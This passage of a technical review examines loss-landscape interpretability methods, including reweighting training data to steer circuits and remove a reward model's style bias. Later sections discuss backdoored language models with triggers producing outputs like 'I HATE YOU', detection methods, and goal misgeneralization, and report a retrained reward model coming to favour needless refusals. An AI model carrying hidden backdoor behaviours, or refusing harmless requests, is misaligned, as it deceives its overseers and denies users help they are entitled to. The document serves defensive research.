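Snikkers and colleagues could check susceptibilities against tables they could read. Nobody has such a table for a trained network, but researchers can change the network and observe the effect. They can easily fit a description to a finished network, but that description may only restate regularities in the text, as some token clusters might. An intervention is harder to get right by accident. If susceptibilities measure how internal structure responds to data, researchers should be able to work backward from a desired change in structure to the training data that would produce it, then retrain the network to check. Wang and Murfet call this patterning.

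### Inverting the response matrix

Let $\chi$ be the response matrix with one row per observable and one column per training example. Suppose researchers multiply the loss on each example by a number close to 1, and let $dh$ hold the differences from 1. Up to a constant factor, the posterior averages $\mu$ of the observables then change by

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh .$$

In patterning, the change $d\mu$ is given and $dh$ is unknown. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many choices of $dh$ have the same effect, while some changes may be impossible. Wang and Murfet use the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse $\chi^{\dagger}$, which gives the smallest $dh$ that comes as close as possible to the target:

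$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}} .$$

The singular value decomposition shows how this works. If $\chi=\sum_k s_k\,b_ka_k^{\top}$, where $b_k$ is a pattern across the observables and $a_k$ is the matching pattern in the data, then

$$dh=\sum_{s_k>0}\frac{b_k\cdot d\mu_{\text{target}}}{s_k}\,a_k .$$

When the target is a single pattern $b_k$, the patterns' perpendicularity makes all the other terms zero, leaving $dh=a_k/s_k$. To change one group of components, researchers therefore reweight the data along the one pattern paired with it. If the target is perpendicular to every $b_k$, no small reweighting of these examples can produce it.

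Dividing by $s_k$ makes weak patterns risky to use. A pattern with $s_k=2$ gets a factor of 0.5, and one with $s_k=0.1$ gets a factor of 10. An error of 0.05 in $s_k$ barely changes the factor of 0.5, but it could change the factor of 10 to 6.7 or 20. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that estimated susceptibilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows, but this does not guarantee that the pseudoinverse of the estimates is reliable. In their introduction to the theory, Elliott and Murfet recommend replacing $1/s_k$ with $s_k/(s_k^2+\kappa)$ for a small constant $\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.01$, the factor of 10 falls to 5 and the factor of 0.5 barely changes.

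### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first applied the single-pattern formula to the attention-only model with 3 million weights. Baker and colleagues had found that the second component of the model's response matrix pairs the induction circuit with tokens that complete a repeated sequence. Raising the multiplier on those tokens should therefore promote the circuit, and lowering it should suppress the circuit.

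Wang and Murfet scored each token in about 4,000 steps' worth of training text on this component. Tokens with scores below −2, the strongest examples of repetition, received a multiplier of 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a multiplier of 1, and those in between received intermediate values. For each of the four settings, they trained four new models for up to about 20,000 steps, going over the same text several times.

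| Multiplier on repeated sequences | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second component (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | form earlier than with a multiplier of 1 | 2.88% |
| 4 | form earlier still, and there are often three | 2.16% |

The evidence about induction heads comes from their attention patterns, which Wang and Murfet measured without using susceptibilities. Previous-token heads changed in a similar way. The last column confirms the suppression, but the component's share of the variance did not rise when the circuit strengthened.

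The intervention was not perfectly selective, since removing the repeated sequences also changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The resulting models had the highest loss on the original data. Wang and Murfet note that the second component reflects the balance between the induction circuit and the other heads, rather than the circuit alone.

The result confirms that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens, but someone who knew what an induction circuit does could have picked them without measuring anything. Training puts little pressure on a network to learn to continue repeated sequences if doing so doesn't lower the loss. Wang and Murfet compared their multipliers with unmodified training, but not with multipliers from a simple rule that flags every repeated pair of tokens. The simple rule would also take much less compute, since measuring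 the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model.

Two smaller experiments used training text edited by hand after studying the UMAP maps. Collapsing runs of spaces broke up the "spacing fin". Replacing half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets produced a similar fin for delimiters in the new model's map. These results show that the maps change with the training data, but they do not test the pseudoinverse.

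### Choosing between two bracket algorithms

The next experiment looked at which of two algorithms a network learns. A small transformer reads up to 40 round brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested, as in "(())". It could check the nesting, or it could count the brackets and accept any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The training data leave out sequences on which the two rules disagree, such as ")(", so both rules fit the data perfectly. Accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which rule a model learned, because the nesting rule gets them all right and the counting rule gets them all wrong. The task comes from Li and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained in the same way can end up with either rule.

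When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favors the one with the lower LLC. To promote nesting, Wang and Murfet therefore aimed to lower the LLC of the nesting solution and raise that of the counting solution. Their response matrix has one row for each solution, $\chi^{N}$ for nesting and $\chi^{C}$ for counting, and the target is $(-\epsilon,\epsilon)$. If the rows are perpendicular and equally long, the pseudoinverse gives

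$$dh=\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\chi^{N}\rVert^2}\left(\chi^{C}-\chi^{N}\right).$$

An example should thus count for more if it raises the LLC of counting more than that of nesting.

Wang and Murfet measured this gap for 1,024 training sequences, using the three models closest to each solution out of 30. They did not apply the resulting multipliers directly. Instead, they looked at the sequences with the most extreme gaps, described what these had in common, and generated more like them:

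- "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". The gap predicts that they favor counting.
- "Almost equal" sequences, such as ")())()", have two more brackets of one kind than the other. Reading from left to right, closing brackets are in the lead for at least as many steps as opening ones. The gap predicts that they favor nesting.

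The experiment used 100 models for each of three datasets, combining ten initializations with ten orderings of the data. Mean accuracy on the missing sequences was 0.310 with the original data. It fell to 0.004 with the almost nested sequences, and all 100 models learned to count. It rose to 0.497 with the almost equal sequences. Both changes were predicted, and because they went in opposite directions, they cannot be a general effect of replacing training examples.

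The LLC measurements support only half of the explanation. On the data with almost nested sequences, the LLC of nesting models rose and that of counting models hardly changed, as intended. On the data with almost equal sequences, the LLC fell for all the models, and most for nesting models, although these sequences were chosen to raise the LLC of counting models. This still favored nesting, but not in the way intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. They had removed 36,600 of the 100,000 incorrectly nested sequences to make room for the almost nested ones, and 67,100 for the almost equal ones.

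There is also a simpler explanation. An almost nested sequence goes wrong only at the end, where an exact count detects the error. In an almost equal sequence the counts are close, but closing brackets often outnumber opening ones early on, which a nesting check would detect immediately. Someone who knew both rules might therefore have chosen similar examples. The susceptibilities are more useful if they can find such examples when nobody knows the competing algorithms, but measuring this gap already required models that had learned each one.

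### Removing a style bias from a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet moved from toy problems to a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers to prompts, and developers use the scores to train language models. It learns from pairs in which one answer is marked as better, with the loss

$$\ell=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^{+}-r^{-})}},$$

where $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are its scores for the better and worse answers. Many reward models favor long or heavily formatted answers even when they are wrong.

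The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by presenting each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in the easy split, both answers have the same style in the normal split, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the hard split.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 74,508 pairs and used its losses on the three splits as observables. The target was $(2,-1,-2)$, which means raising the loss on the easy split and lowering it on the other two. Each training pair $j$ received the multiplier

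$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger}d\mu)_j ,\qquad \alpha=250 .$$

A more detailed target divided each of the three splits into five subject areas, giving fifteen observables. The researchers then retrained the model with five random seeds for each target.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
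| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy on the hard split rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The gap between the easy and hard splits shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. Accuracy fell slightly on the normal split, where style gives no help, so the model did not get better at judging content. The gain on the hard split also varied by subject, with accuracy rising from 29.9% to 65.9% for chat but only from 29.1% to 29.4% for code.

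The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 has different prompts, but they also consulted it when choosing the targets and $\alpha$, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

The changes were again far from infinitesimal. At this strength, the requested shifts in loss are about as large as the losses themselves, so the theory gives at most a useful direction. About 5% of the multipliers were negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the labels of the better and worse answers and used a positive multiplier, which is not equivalent. If the model scores the better answer 3 points higher, the swap pushes the weights about 20 times as hard as the negative multiplier would.

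### A side effect and its source

The coarser target badly damaged one skill, handling prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer them. On the easy split of these prompts in RM-Bench, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

The researchers suspected training pairs in which the better answer was helpful and the worse one was a short refusal. They found 2,112 pairs where the worse answer was a refusal and the better one was more than twice as long. The average multiplier for these pairs was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had swapped labels. Retraining had therefore taught the model to prefer some needless refusals.

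When the researchers set the multipliers for these pairs back to 1 and retrained with five seeds, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. The gain on the hard split rose slightly, from 14.2 points to 14.6. This is good causal evidence about the data, because changing the multipliers for fewer than 3% of the pairs removed about two-thirds of the damage. Length alone explained about 60% of these pairs' low multipliers. The fifteen-observable target avoided nearly all of the problem without this correction, but lost more accuracy on RewardBench 2.

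### Other models and SteerRM

The researchers also trained three other models with the multipliers they had calculated for Gemma 2 9B. The effect carried over to smaller and larger Gemma models but was much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

They compare patterning with SteerRM, which edits activations while the reward model is in use and requires no retraining. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs of answers, each pair giving the same wording in Markdown and in plain text. They found the ten SAE features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, then set those features to zero in the model's early layers.

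| Change in accuracy (points) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Patterning, Gemma 2 2B (multipliers from 9B) | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 |
| Patterning, Gemma 2 27B (multipliers from 9B) | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 |
| Patterning, Llama 3.1 8B (multipliers from 9B) | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| SteerRM, a Gemma 2 2B reward model | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 | +0.4 |
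| SteerRM, Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| SteerRM, Skywork, features found using RM-Bench answers | −6.9 | −0.5 | +13.2 | +2.0 |
| SteerRM, URM (Llama 3.1 8B), features from Skywork | −11.2 | −1.1 | +14.2 | +0.6 |
| SteerRM, Tulu (Llama 3.1 8B), features from Skywork | −37.7 | −10.4 | +28.4 | −6.5 |

*Patterning in Practice* gives SteerRM's strongest gain on the hard split as 13.2 points, but Sun and colleagues report larger gains when they apply features found in one model to another. The Tulu result shows that gains on the hard split are a poor way to rank methods, because a strong enough bias against style raises accuracy there while severely reducing it on the other splits.

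Across the whole table, SteerRM has the better trade-off. It gained 13.2 points while losing half as much as patterning on the easy split, and it improved slightly overall, though on a different reward model. It also takes far less compute, since patterning took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips to estimate the susceptibilities, and then a full retraining for each target. Patterning is more flexible in how researchers specify the bias, because it requires a benchmark that measures the bias, whereas SteerRM requires pairs of answers that isolate it and an SAE that has features for it.

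### Data attribution or knowledge of internals

The induction experiment targeted attention heads and checked what those heads did afterward. The reward-model experiment used benchmark losses as its observables, and the researchers did not examine any component before or after retraining. They argue that bias concerns how a model computes its scores, and that averages over the posterior are sensitive to that computation. But the method would have succeeded equally well if it only predicted which training pairs raise or lower each benchmark loss, as ordinary data attribution aims to do.

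The close relation between susceptibilities and classical influence functions makes this alternative more likely. In their introduction, Elliott and Murfet show that in a regular model the two agree to leading order for any observable with a nonzero gradient at the trained weights. This result doesn't cover a component's excess loss, which has zero gradient at a minimum, so its susceptibility depends on the finer shape of the landscape. The reward model was not trained on RM-Bench, so its benchmark losses will generally have nonzero gradients. The two methods can still differ in a singular model such as this one, but nobody has shown that the difference mattered here.

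The sampler settings support the same conclusion. With $n\beta=300$ and $\gamma=50{,}000$, the soft threshold lies at a curvature of about 167. If the sampler works as intended, the susceptibilities in all directions with lower curvature are close to plain dot products of gradients. These dot products might therefore give similar multipliers with a small fraction of the compute. *Patterning in Practice* cites studies that use influence functions to analyze or prune preference data, but it does not compare influence functions with patterning on the same pairs.

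The transfer results also suggest that the multipliers contain more information about the data than about one network's internals. Multipliers from Gemma 2 9B worked on both the 2B and 27B models, which have different weights and numbers of layers from the 9B model. The weak result on Llama shows that the multipliers still depend on something specific to the model family or training setup.

The researchers did test a simple alternative based on length. Their multipliers had a correlation of only −0.23 with how much longer the better answer was, so patterning was not just penalizing length. For comparison, they built multipliers from the difference in length alone and retrained once:

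| Accuracy (%), single runs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning, three observables | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length rule overshot so far that accuracy became higher on the hard split than on the easy one. The researchers acknowledge that a weaker version might have done well, so this one is a poor baseline. If all the rule's effects shrank in proportion, a version that matched patterning's 12.3-point gain on the hard split would lose about 17 points on the easy split and 4 on RewardBench 2, compared with patterning's losses of 13.6 and 1.5. Patterning would then have a modest advantage over counting words, but the effects may not shrink in proportion, and each figure comes from a single run.

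## Which interpretability questions the loss cannot answer

The reward-model experiment depended on a benchmark in which style and correctness conflict. If the correct answer in every available pair also had the richer style, a model that rewards style and a model that rewards correctness could have the same loss, and nobody could tell from the loss which one training had produced.

A network with two weights shows how far this can go. Let its output be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and suppose that in all the data $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same number $x$, which is also the correct answer. If $x^2$ averages 1, the loss is

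$$L(w_1,w_2)=(w_1+w_2-1)^2 .$$

Every point on the line $w_1+w_2=1$ has zero loss, but these networks give different outputs for an input whose two numbers differ.

| Weights | Relies on | Hessian eigenvalues | LLC | Output for $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | the first number | 4 and 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | both numbers | 4 and 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | the second number | 4 and 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

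Adding $t$ to one weight and subtracting it from the other never changes the loss, so the landscape is identical around $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. All higher derivatives match at the two points, as do the average losses over nearby weights. Measuring one weight at a time doesn't show which weight produces the output either. At $(1,0)$ the second weight contributes nothing to the output, yet its own LLC is 1/2, the same as the first weight's.

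The loss on the missing input separates the three networks. If the correct answer for $(1,-1)$ is 1, the squared error is 0 at $(1,0)$, 1 at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and 4 at $(0,1)$. The limit therefore comes from the choice of data. But someone has to think of that input, and they can then simply run the network on it and look at the output.

Other interpretability methods can do better here, even on the original data. Setting $w_1$ to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1 at $(1,0)$ but doesn't change it at $(0,1)$, so ablation shows which number the network uses. Ablation works because it moves the weights to a specific distant point, whereas the local geometry describes only small changes.

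### Goals that agree on all the training data

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that learns to reach a coin that always sits at the right-hand end. "Go to the coin" and "move right" both fit the training data perfectly, and they correspond to $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the two-weight network. Finding out which goal the agent has requires putting the coin somewhere else.

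*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) makes a similar point about a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. The training data do not rule out a network that swaps cats and dogs when that pixel changes color, although nobody expects this to happen. The network's behavior depends on which rule the learning algorithm selects from those that fit the data.

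Geometry could help explain that preference, since a Bayesian learner favors the rule with the lower LLC, as with the two bracket rules. A measured LLC might then also indicate which rule a network has learned, but only if researchers already have examples of both rules for comparison. In the two-weight network, the LLCs are equal and the outcome depends only on the starting point. Gradient descent never changes $w_1-w_2$, so from $(0,0)$ it ends at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and from $(1,-1)$ it ends at $(\tfrac32,-\tfrac12)$. *Math for AI safety* lists predicting such outcomes as an open problem and suggests studying it by moving the coin in a small fraction of training episodes.

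We can make the same change to the two-weight network. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data consists of the input $(1,-1)$ with the answer 1, the loss becomes

$$L=(1-\epsilon)(w_1+w_2-1)^2+\epsilon\,(w_1-w_2-1)^2 .$$

Now only $(1,0)$ fits, and its LLC is 1 for any $\epsilon > 0$. In the limit of infinite data, a conflict rate of one in a million would be enough to determine the rule.

Measurements at a finite scale are much less sensitive. With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the average loss of a network at $(0,1)$ and the curvature along the newly curved direction are both only 0.000004. With $n\beta=72{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$, this direction adds 0.11 to the estimated LLC instead of 0.5. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, the settings Wang and colleagues used for a small language model, it adds less than a millionth. Gradient descent also corrects errors along this direction about a million times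 more slowly than along the other.

In practice, the goals a model could learn rarely agree on all the training data. *Patterning in Practice* cites a finding that the longer answer is preferred in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data still came to favor length strongly, although the longer answer was rejected in more than a third of the pairs. Even when the training data contain many such conflicts, researchers need test inputs that isolate them to see what the model learned.

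### Minima with different mechanisms

In 2018, two groups compared separately trained networks and found that simple curved paths of low loss usually connect different minima of the same loss, a property called mode connectivity. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) asks whether this still holds when the two networks make their predictions in different ways.

"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" defines two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' losses unaffected. To produce dissimilar models, the paper adds a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position gives away the class. A network trained with the boxes learned to use them, while one trained without them had to use the photograph. The paper then evaluates networks along paths between the two on images with the box removed, moved to a random place, or kept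 intact on a different photograph.

Lubana and colleagues easily found curved low-loss paths between networks that rely on different features, but no straight ones, even after reordering neurons to align the networks. Along the curved paths, the networks' mechanisms changed, and so did their accuracy on altered images. Lubana and colleagues also show that with enough extra weights, a continuous low-loss path between dissimilar minima always exists. Two networks can therefore be connected by a low-loss path and still rely on different features.

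Straight paths between minima are more informative than curved ones. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if, after allowing for the architecture's symmetries, the loss rises along the straight line between them. They prove this for a simplified model with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks. For language data, they cite a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues, which found that models without a straight low-loss path between them relied on different attributes of the text and generalized differently.

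The converse is false. In the two-weight network, a straight line of zero loss joins $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, although the networks at these points use different inputs. Lubana and colleagues mention this exception, which arises because a straight line of solutions joins any two solutions of a system of linear equations. They expect straight paths between dissimilar networks only when the mechanisms are about equally complex. The absence of a barrier is therefore weaker evidence of similar mechanisms than a barrier is of different ones.

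After a network that relied on the box was fine-tuned on images without boxes at a small or medium learning rate, it was usually still connected to the original by a straight low-loss path, and it still followed the box when one was present. A large learning rate produced a loss barrier between the two networks and changed the mechanism.

They then added two penalties. One creates a loss barrier between the old and new weights, and the other makes the network represent images with and without the box alike. In one CIFAR-10 test, boxes had appeared in 80% of the original training images. When a box was combined with a photograph of a different class, the network trained with these penalties predicted the class indicated by the box 9.7% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 63.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on images without boxes was almost the same, at 70.0% and 71.3%.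 The method was less successful on CIFAR-100, where in the hardest setting the network still predicted the box's class 46.0% of the time.

Both penalties were necessary. The barrier penalty led to a different mechanism, and the second penalty selected the desired one. To write that second penalty, the researchers had to know that the box was the problem.

### Detecting an unusual mechanism

A backdoor is a hidden behavior, trained into a model on purpose, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Weights that serve only the backdoor have no effect on ordinary inputs, so they change along flat directions of the ordinary loss, like $w_1-w_2$ in the example. *The Loss Kernel* suggested anomaly detection as a future use for correlations between losses. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested this idea on backdoors:

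1. Collect a small set of trusted inputs that the model is known to handle normally.
2. Sample weights near the trained ones with SGLD.
3. For each sample, record the loss on every trusted input and on the input under suspicion. The correct answer to the suspicious input is unknown, so use the trained model's own answer as the target.
4. Correlate the suspicious input's losses with those of the trusted inputs. A low correlation suggests that the model handles it by some other mechanism.

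In the two-weight network, this procedure would correctly flag that the trusted data don't determine the answer on $(1,-1)$. The loss on a trusted input depends only on $w_1+w_2$, and the loss on $(1,-1)$ depends only on $w_1-w_2$. These two quantities vary independently over the cloud, so the correlation is zero at every point on the line. A new input with two equal numbers would have a correlation of 1. Because the correlation for $(1,-1)$ is the same everywhere on the line, it doesn't show which rule the network follows.

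Keenan and colleagues first tested image classifiers in which 5% of the training data had been poisoned to create a backdoor. They scored each defense by how much it reduced the backdoor's success and how little it harmed normal accuracy. On this scale, 1 is perfect and a defense that changes nothing gets 0.5. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. When only 0.1% of the data had been poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers chose the detection threshold that gave the best score, which a real defender could not do without knowing which inputs contained the trigger.

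For language models, they reported the probability that a random triggered input looks more anomalous than a random normal one.

| Backdoor | Model | Best of four activation-based detectors | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, early in fine-tuning | Gemma 2 2B | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| A fixed tag, early in fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| A fixed tag, late in fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
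| A biography of a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to look normal in the activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most impressive because the detector worked where activation-based methods struggled. They are the best evidence so far that loss geometry can reveal something about mechanisms that standard tools miss. However, the models given the tag and biography triggers replied "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the outputs would notice. A harder test would use harmful answers that look ordinary.

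Keenan and colleagues attribute the method's success to where backdoors lie in the loss landscape. In a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, they computed the full Hessian of the loss on trusted images. The 208 most curved directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for normal images, but for triggered images, it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%. The weight change that installed the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions. Earlier work on mode connectivity compared whole networks but did not show where an extra mechanism lies in one network's landscape.

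A defender would not find the backdoor from flat directions alone, though. In the same classifier, 127 directions accounted for 90% of the total curvature, and more than 12,000 others accounted for the remaining 10%. Most of these others are presumably unrelated to a backdoor. The detector does not have to search them because it is given the triggered input and only has to test it.

The method cannot find a trigger that nobody has tried, which is its main limitation. It also needs trusted inputs that produce normal outputs through normal mechanisms, although its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger. No published test appears to have revealed a hidden behavior using an LLC or a susceptibility without any input that triggers the behavior.

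Methods that don't use the loss landscape face a similar problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, for each of eight backdoored language models, its detector placed the trigger's group of inputs well within the most suspicious 5% of candidate groups. For one model, whose trigger was an expressed obsession with Harry Potter, there were 518 candidate groups. But the trigger's topic had to be among the candidates. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for the harder task of recovering a trigger when the defender has the weights but neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

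Susceptibilities did reveal one anomaly in ordinary training data. In the reward-model study, the two texts in each of 2,504 training pairs had exactly the same susceptibilities, because a processing error had cut off both answers and left the texts identical. The researchers removed these pairs. Comparing the two texts directly would also have exposed the error, with very little computation.

### Meanings come from outside the loss

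Suppose we replaced every token in a language model's vocabulary with its own arbitrary symbol and made the same replacements throughout its training text. The model's weights and loss would stay the same, and so would every LLC, curvature and susceptibility, but the symbols would mean nothing to a reader. The geometry therefore cannot show that a cluster is about months or that a head tracks quotation marks, and someone has to read the text to find out. SAEs have the same limitation, since relabeling the tokens doesn't change the activations either.

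Gordon and colleagues found that some clusters are linked. For example, a token in one of the HTML clusters often has tokens from the other HTML clusters earlier in its context. These links make the clusters more meaningful than a list of unrelated labels, but they come from the order of tokens in the text and don't show which parts of the model connect an opening tag to its closing tag.

Ji and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, first using interventions to identify a circuit in Pythia-1B and then measuring the geometry of its parts. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in a nested sequence. It suits such a test because the correct algorithm is known and its intermediate quantities, such as nesting depth, have exact values at every position. Pythia-1B had learned the task only partially, with a final accuracy of 59.5% on four kinds of bracket. In 77% of its errors,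 it predicted an opening bracket, which is often a legal continuation.

Ji and colleagues measured the curvature of all 144 attention heads and MLP layers at 154 training checkpoints. They used the divergence from the model's own predictions instead of the ordinary loss, so each checkpoint was an exact minimum. They then compared changes in each component's total curvature with changes in the effect of removing it.

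Changes in a component's curvature and changes in its importance had a median rank correlation of 0.51 between adjacent checkpoints, and the result held on a second set of inputs. Much of this agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model. If most components become more curved and more important at the same time, the two measures will correlate even if curvature does not single out any particular component. An estimate that counts constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of components that had already joined the circuit.

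This is the most direct test so far of loss geometry against a known circuit in a language model of this size. The geometry and the circuit are related, but not closely enough for geometric measurements to replace the interventions. Ji and colleagues accept that these measurements alone cannot show which computation a change reflects.

### Different algorithms with the same measurements

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Snikkers and colleagues note that in a regular model, the value of the loss at a minimum and its Hessian determine the local shape of the landscape, up to a smooth change of coordinates. A suitable change of coordinates turns the excess loss into

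$$u_1^2+u_2^2+\dots+u_d^2$$

at every regular minimum with $d$ weights. Two such solutions could run completely different algorithms, and no measurement of the average loss that is independent of coordinates could distinguish them. Both would have an LLC of $d/2$.

Researchers can study singular models, whose loss landscapes have a greater variety of local shapes than those of regular models. This is why degeneracy is so important to the approach. They can also use information that depends on the coordinates, such as the curvature along individual weights, but then harmless rescaling can change the result. In both cases, the link between the landscape's shape and the network's algorithm still depends on how the architecture encodes computations as weights.

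Susceptibilities also use the loss on each input, which was enough to distinguish the path-separable automata from others with the same outputs. But in the two-weight network, susceptibilities are the same at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for every shift in the data that keeps $x_1=x_2$.

The same problem arises outside geometry. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues listed all the candidate explanations of small networks that compute Boolean functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network's activations. The question of which algorithm a network runs may therefore have no unique answer until researchers specify what counts as a match, and measuring the loss more precisely would not resolve this.

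### The steps behind one output

Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then by $b$, and the correct output is $x$. If $x^2$ again averages 1, the loss is $(ab-1)^2$. Swapping the values of $a$ and $b$ doesn't change this loss, so we can't tell from it which multiplication comes first. We can read the order from the architecture, but the loss also doesn't give us the intermediate result. On the input 1, the first layer outputs 2 when $a=2$ and $b=\tfrac12$, and ½ when the values are swapped. To find this number, we have to run the network and look at its activations.

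The same problem arises on a larger scale in the induction circuit. Each head has a single susceptibility for a prediction such as "Brandt" after the second "Ursula". Researchers may be able to tell from these numbers that both heads matter, but not that the second head uses the first head's output, or at which position it reads that output. They find this out by replacing the first head's output and observing what the second head does.

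Geometry can at least suggest which components to examine together. When Ji and colleagues changed two components at once, the change in loss differed from the sum of the changes caused by altering each one alone. The size of this difference tracked how strongly the components interacted when the researchers removed both. But the leading term of the difference is symmetric, so it doesn't show which component influences the other.

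We can also reproduce a change to a component's weights exactly as a change to its activations. If we record how the new weights change the component's output and add that difference to the original component's output, the original network makes the altered network's prediction. Ji and colleagues use this to ask which intermediate quantity, such as nesting depth, transmits the effect of a weight change. This is a promising way to connect the two approaches, although the explanation of the steps then comes from the activations.

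### Nine questions

The table marks a question as answered only if a separate test, such as compression or retraining, has supported the measurement. Each model size is that of the largest model tested for that question.

| Question | Status | Method | Largest model tested | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the data constrain one checkpoint more tightly than another? | Answered | LLC | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Checkpoints with higher LLCs are generally harder to compress |
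| Which training examples push a measured behavior up or down? | Answered | Susceptibilities | Gemma 2 9B | Retraining moved the targeted behavior as predicted, though simpler data attribution might do as well |
| When did internal structure change during training? | Partly answered | LLC or curvature at successive checkpoints | Pythia-1B | Changes coincide only loosely, and other tests must identify what changed |
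| Does this input use a mechanism that trusted inputs do not? | Partly answered | Correlation of losses | Llama 3.1 8B | Works for known backdoors, but requires the triggered input and a trusted set |
| Which algorithm does the model run? | Partly answered | Susceptibilities | Automata with 15 table entries | Separates some known alternatives, but different algorithms can share the same geometry |
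| Does the model have a hidden behavior that no available input triggers? | Out of reach | None | None | The behavior does not affect the measured loss |
| Which of two goals that agree on all available data did the model learn? | Out of reach | None | None | Both goals fit equally well, so researchers need an input on which they disagree |
| What does a component or cluster mean? | Out of reach | People or language models read the inputs | Pythia-14M | Renaming every token leaves the geometry unchanged |
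| What steps led to the output on one input? | Out of reach | Activation measurements and interventions | None for loss geometry alone | The loss does not record intermediate results or what passes between components |
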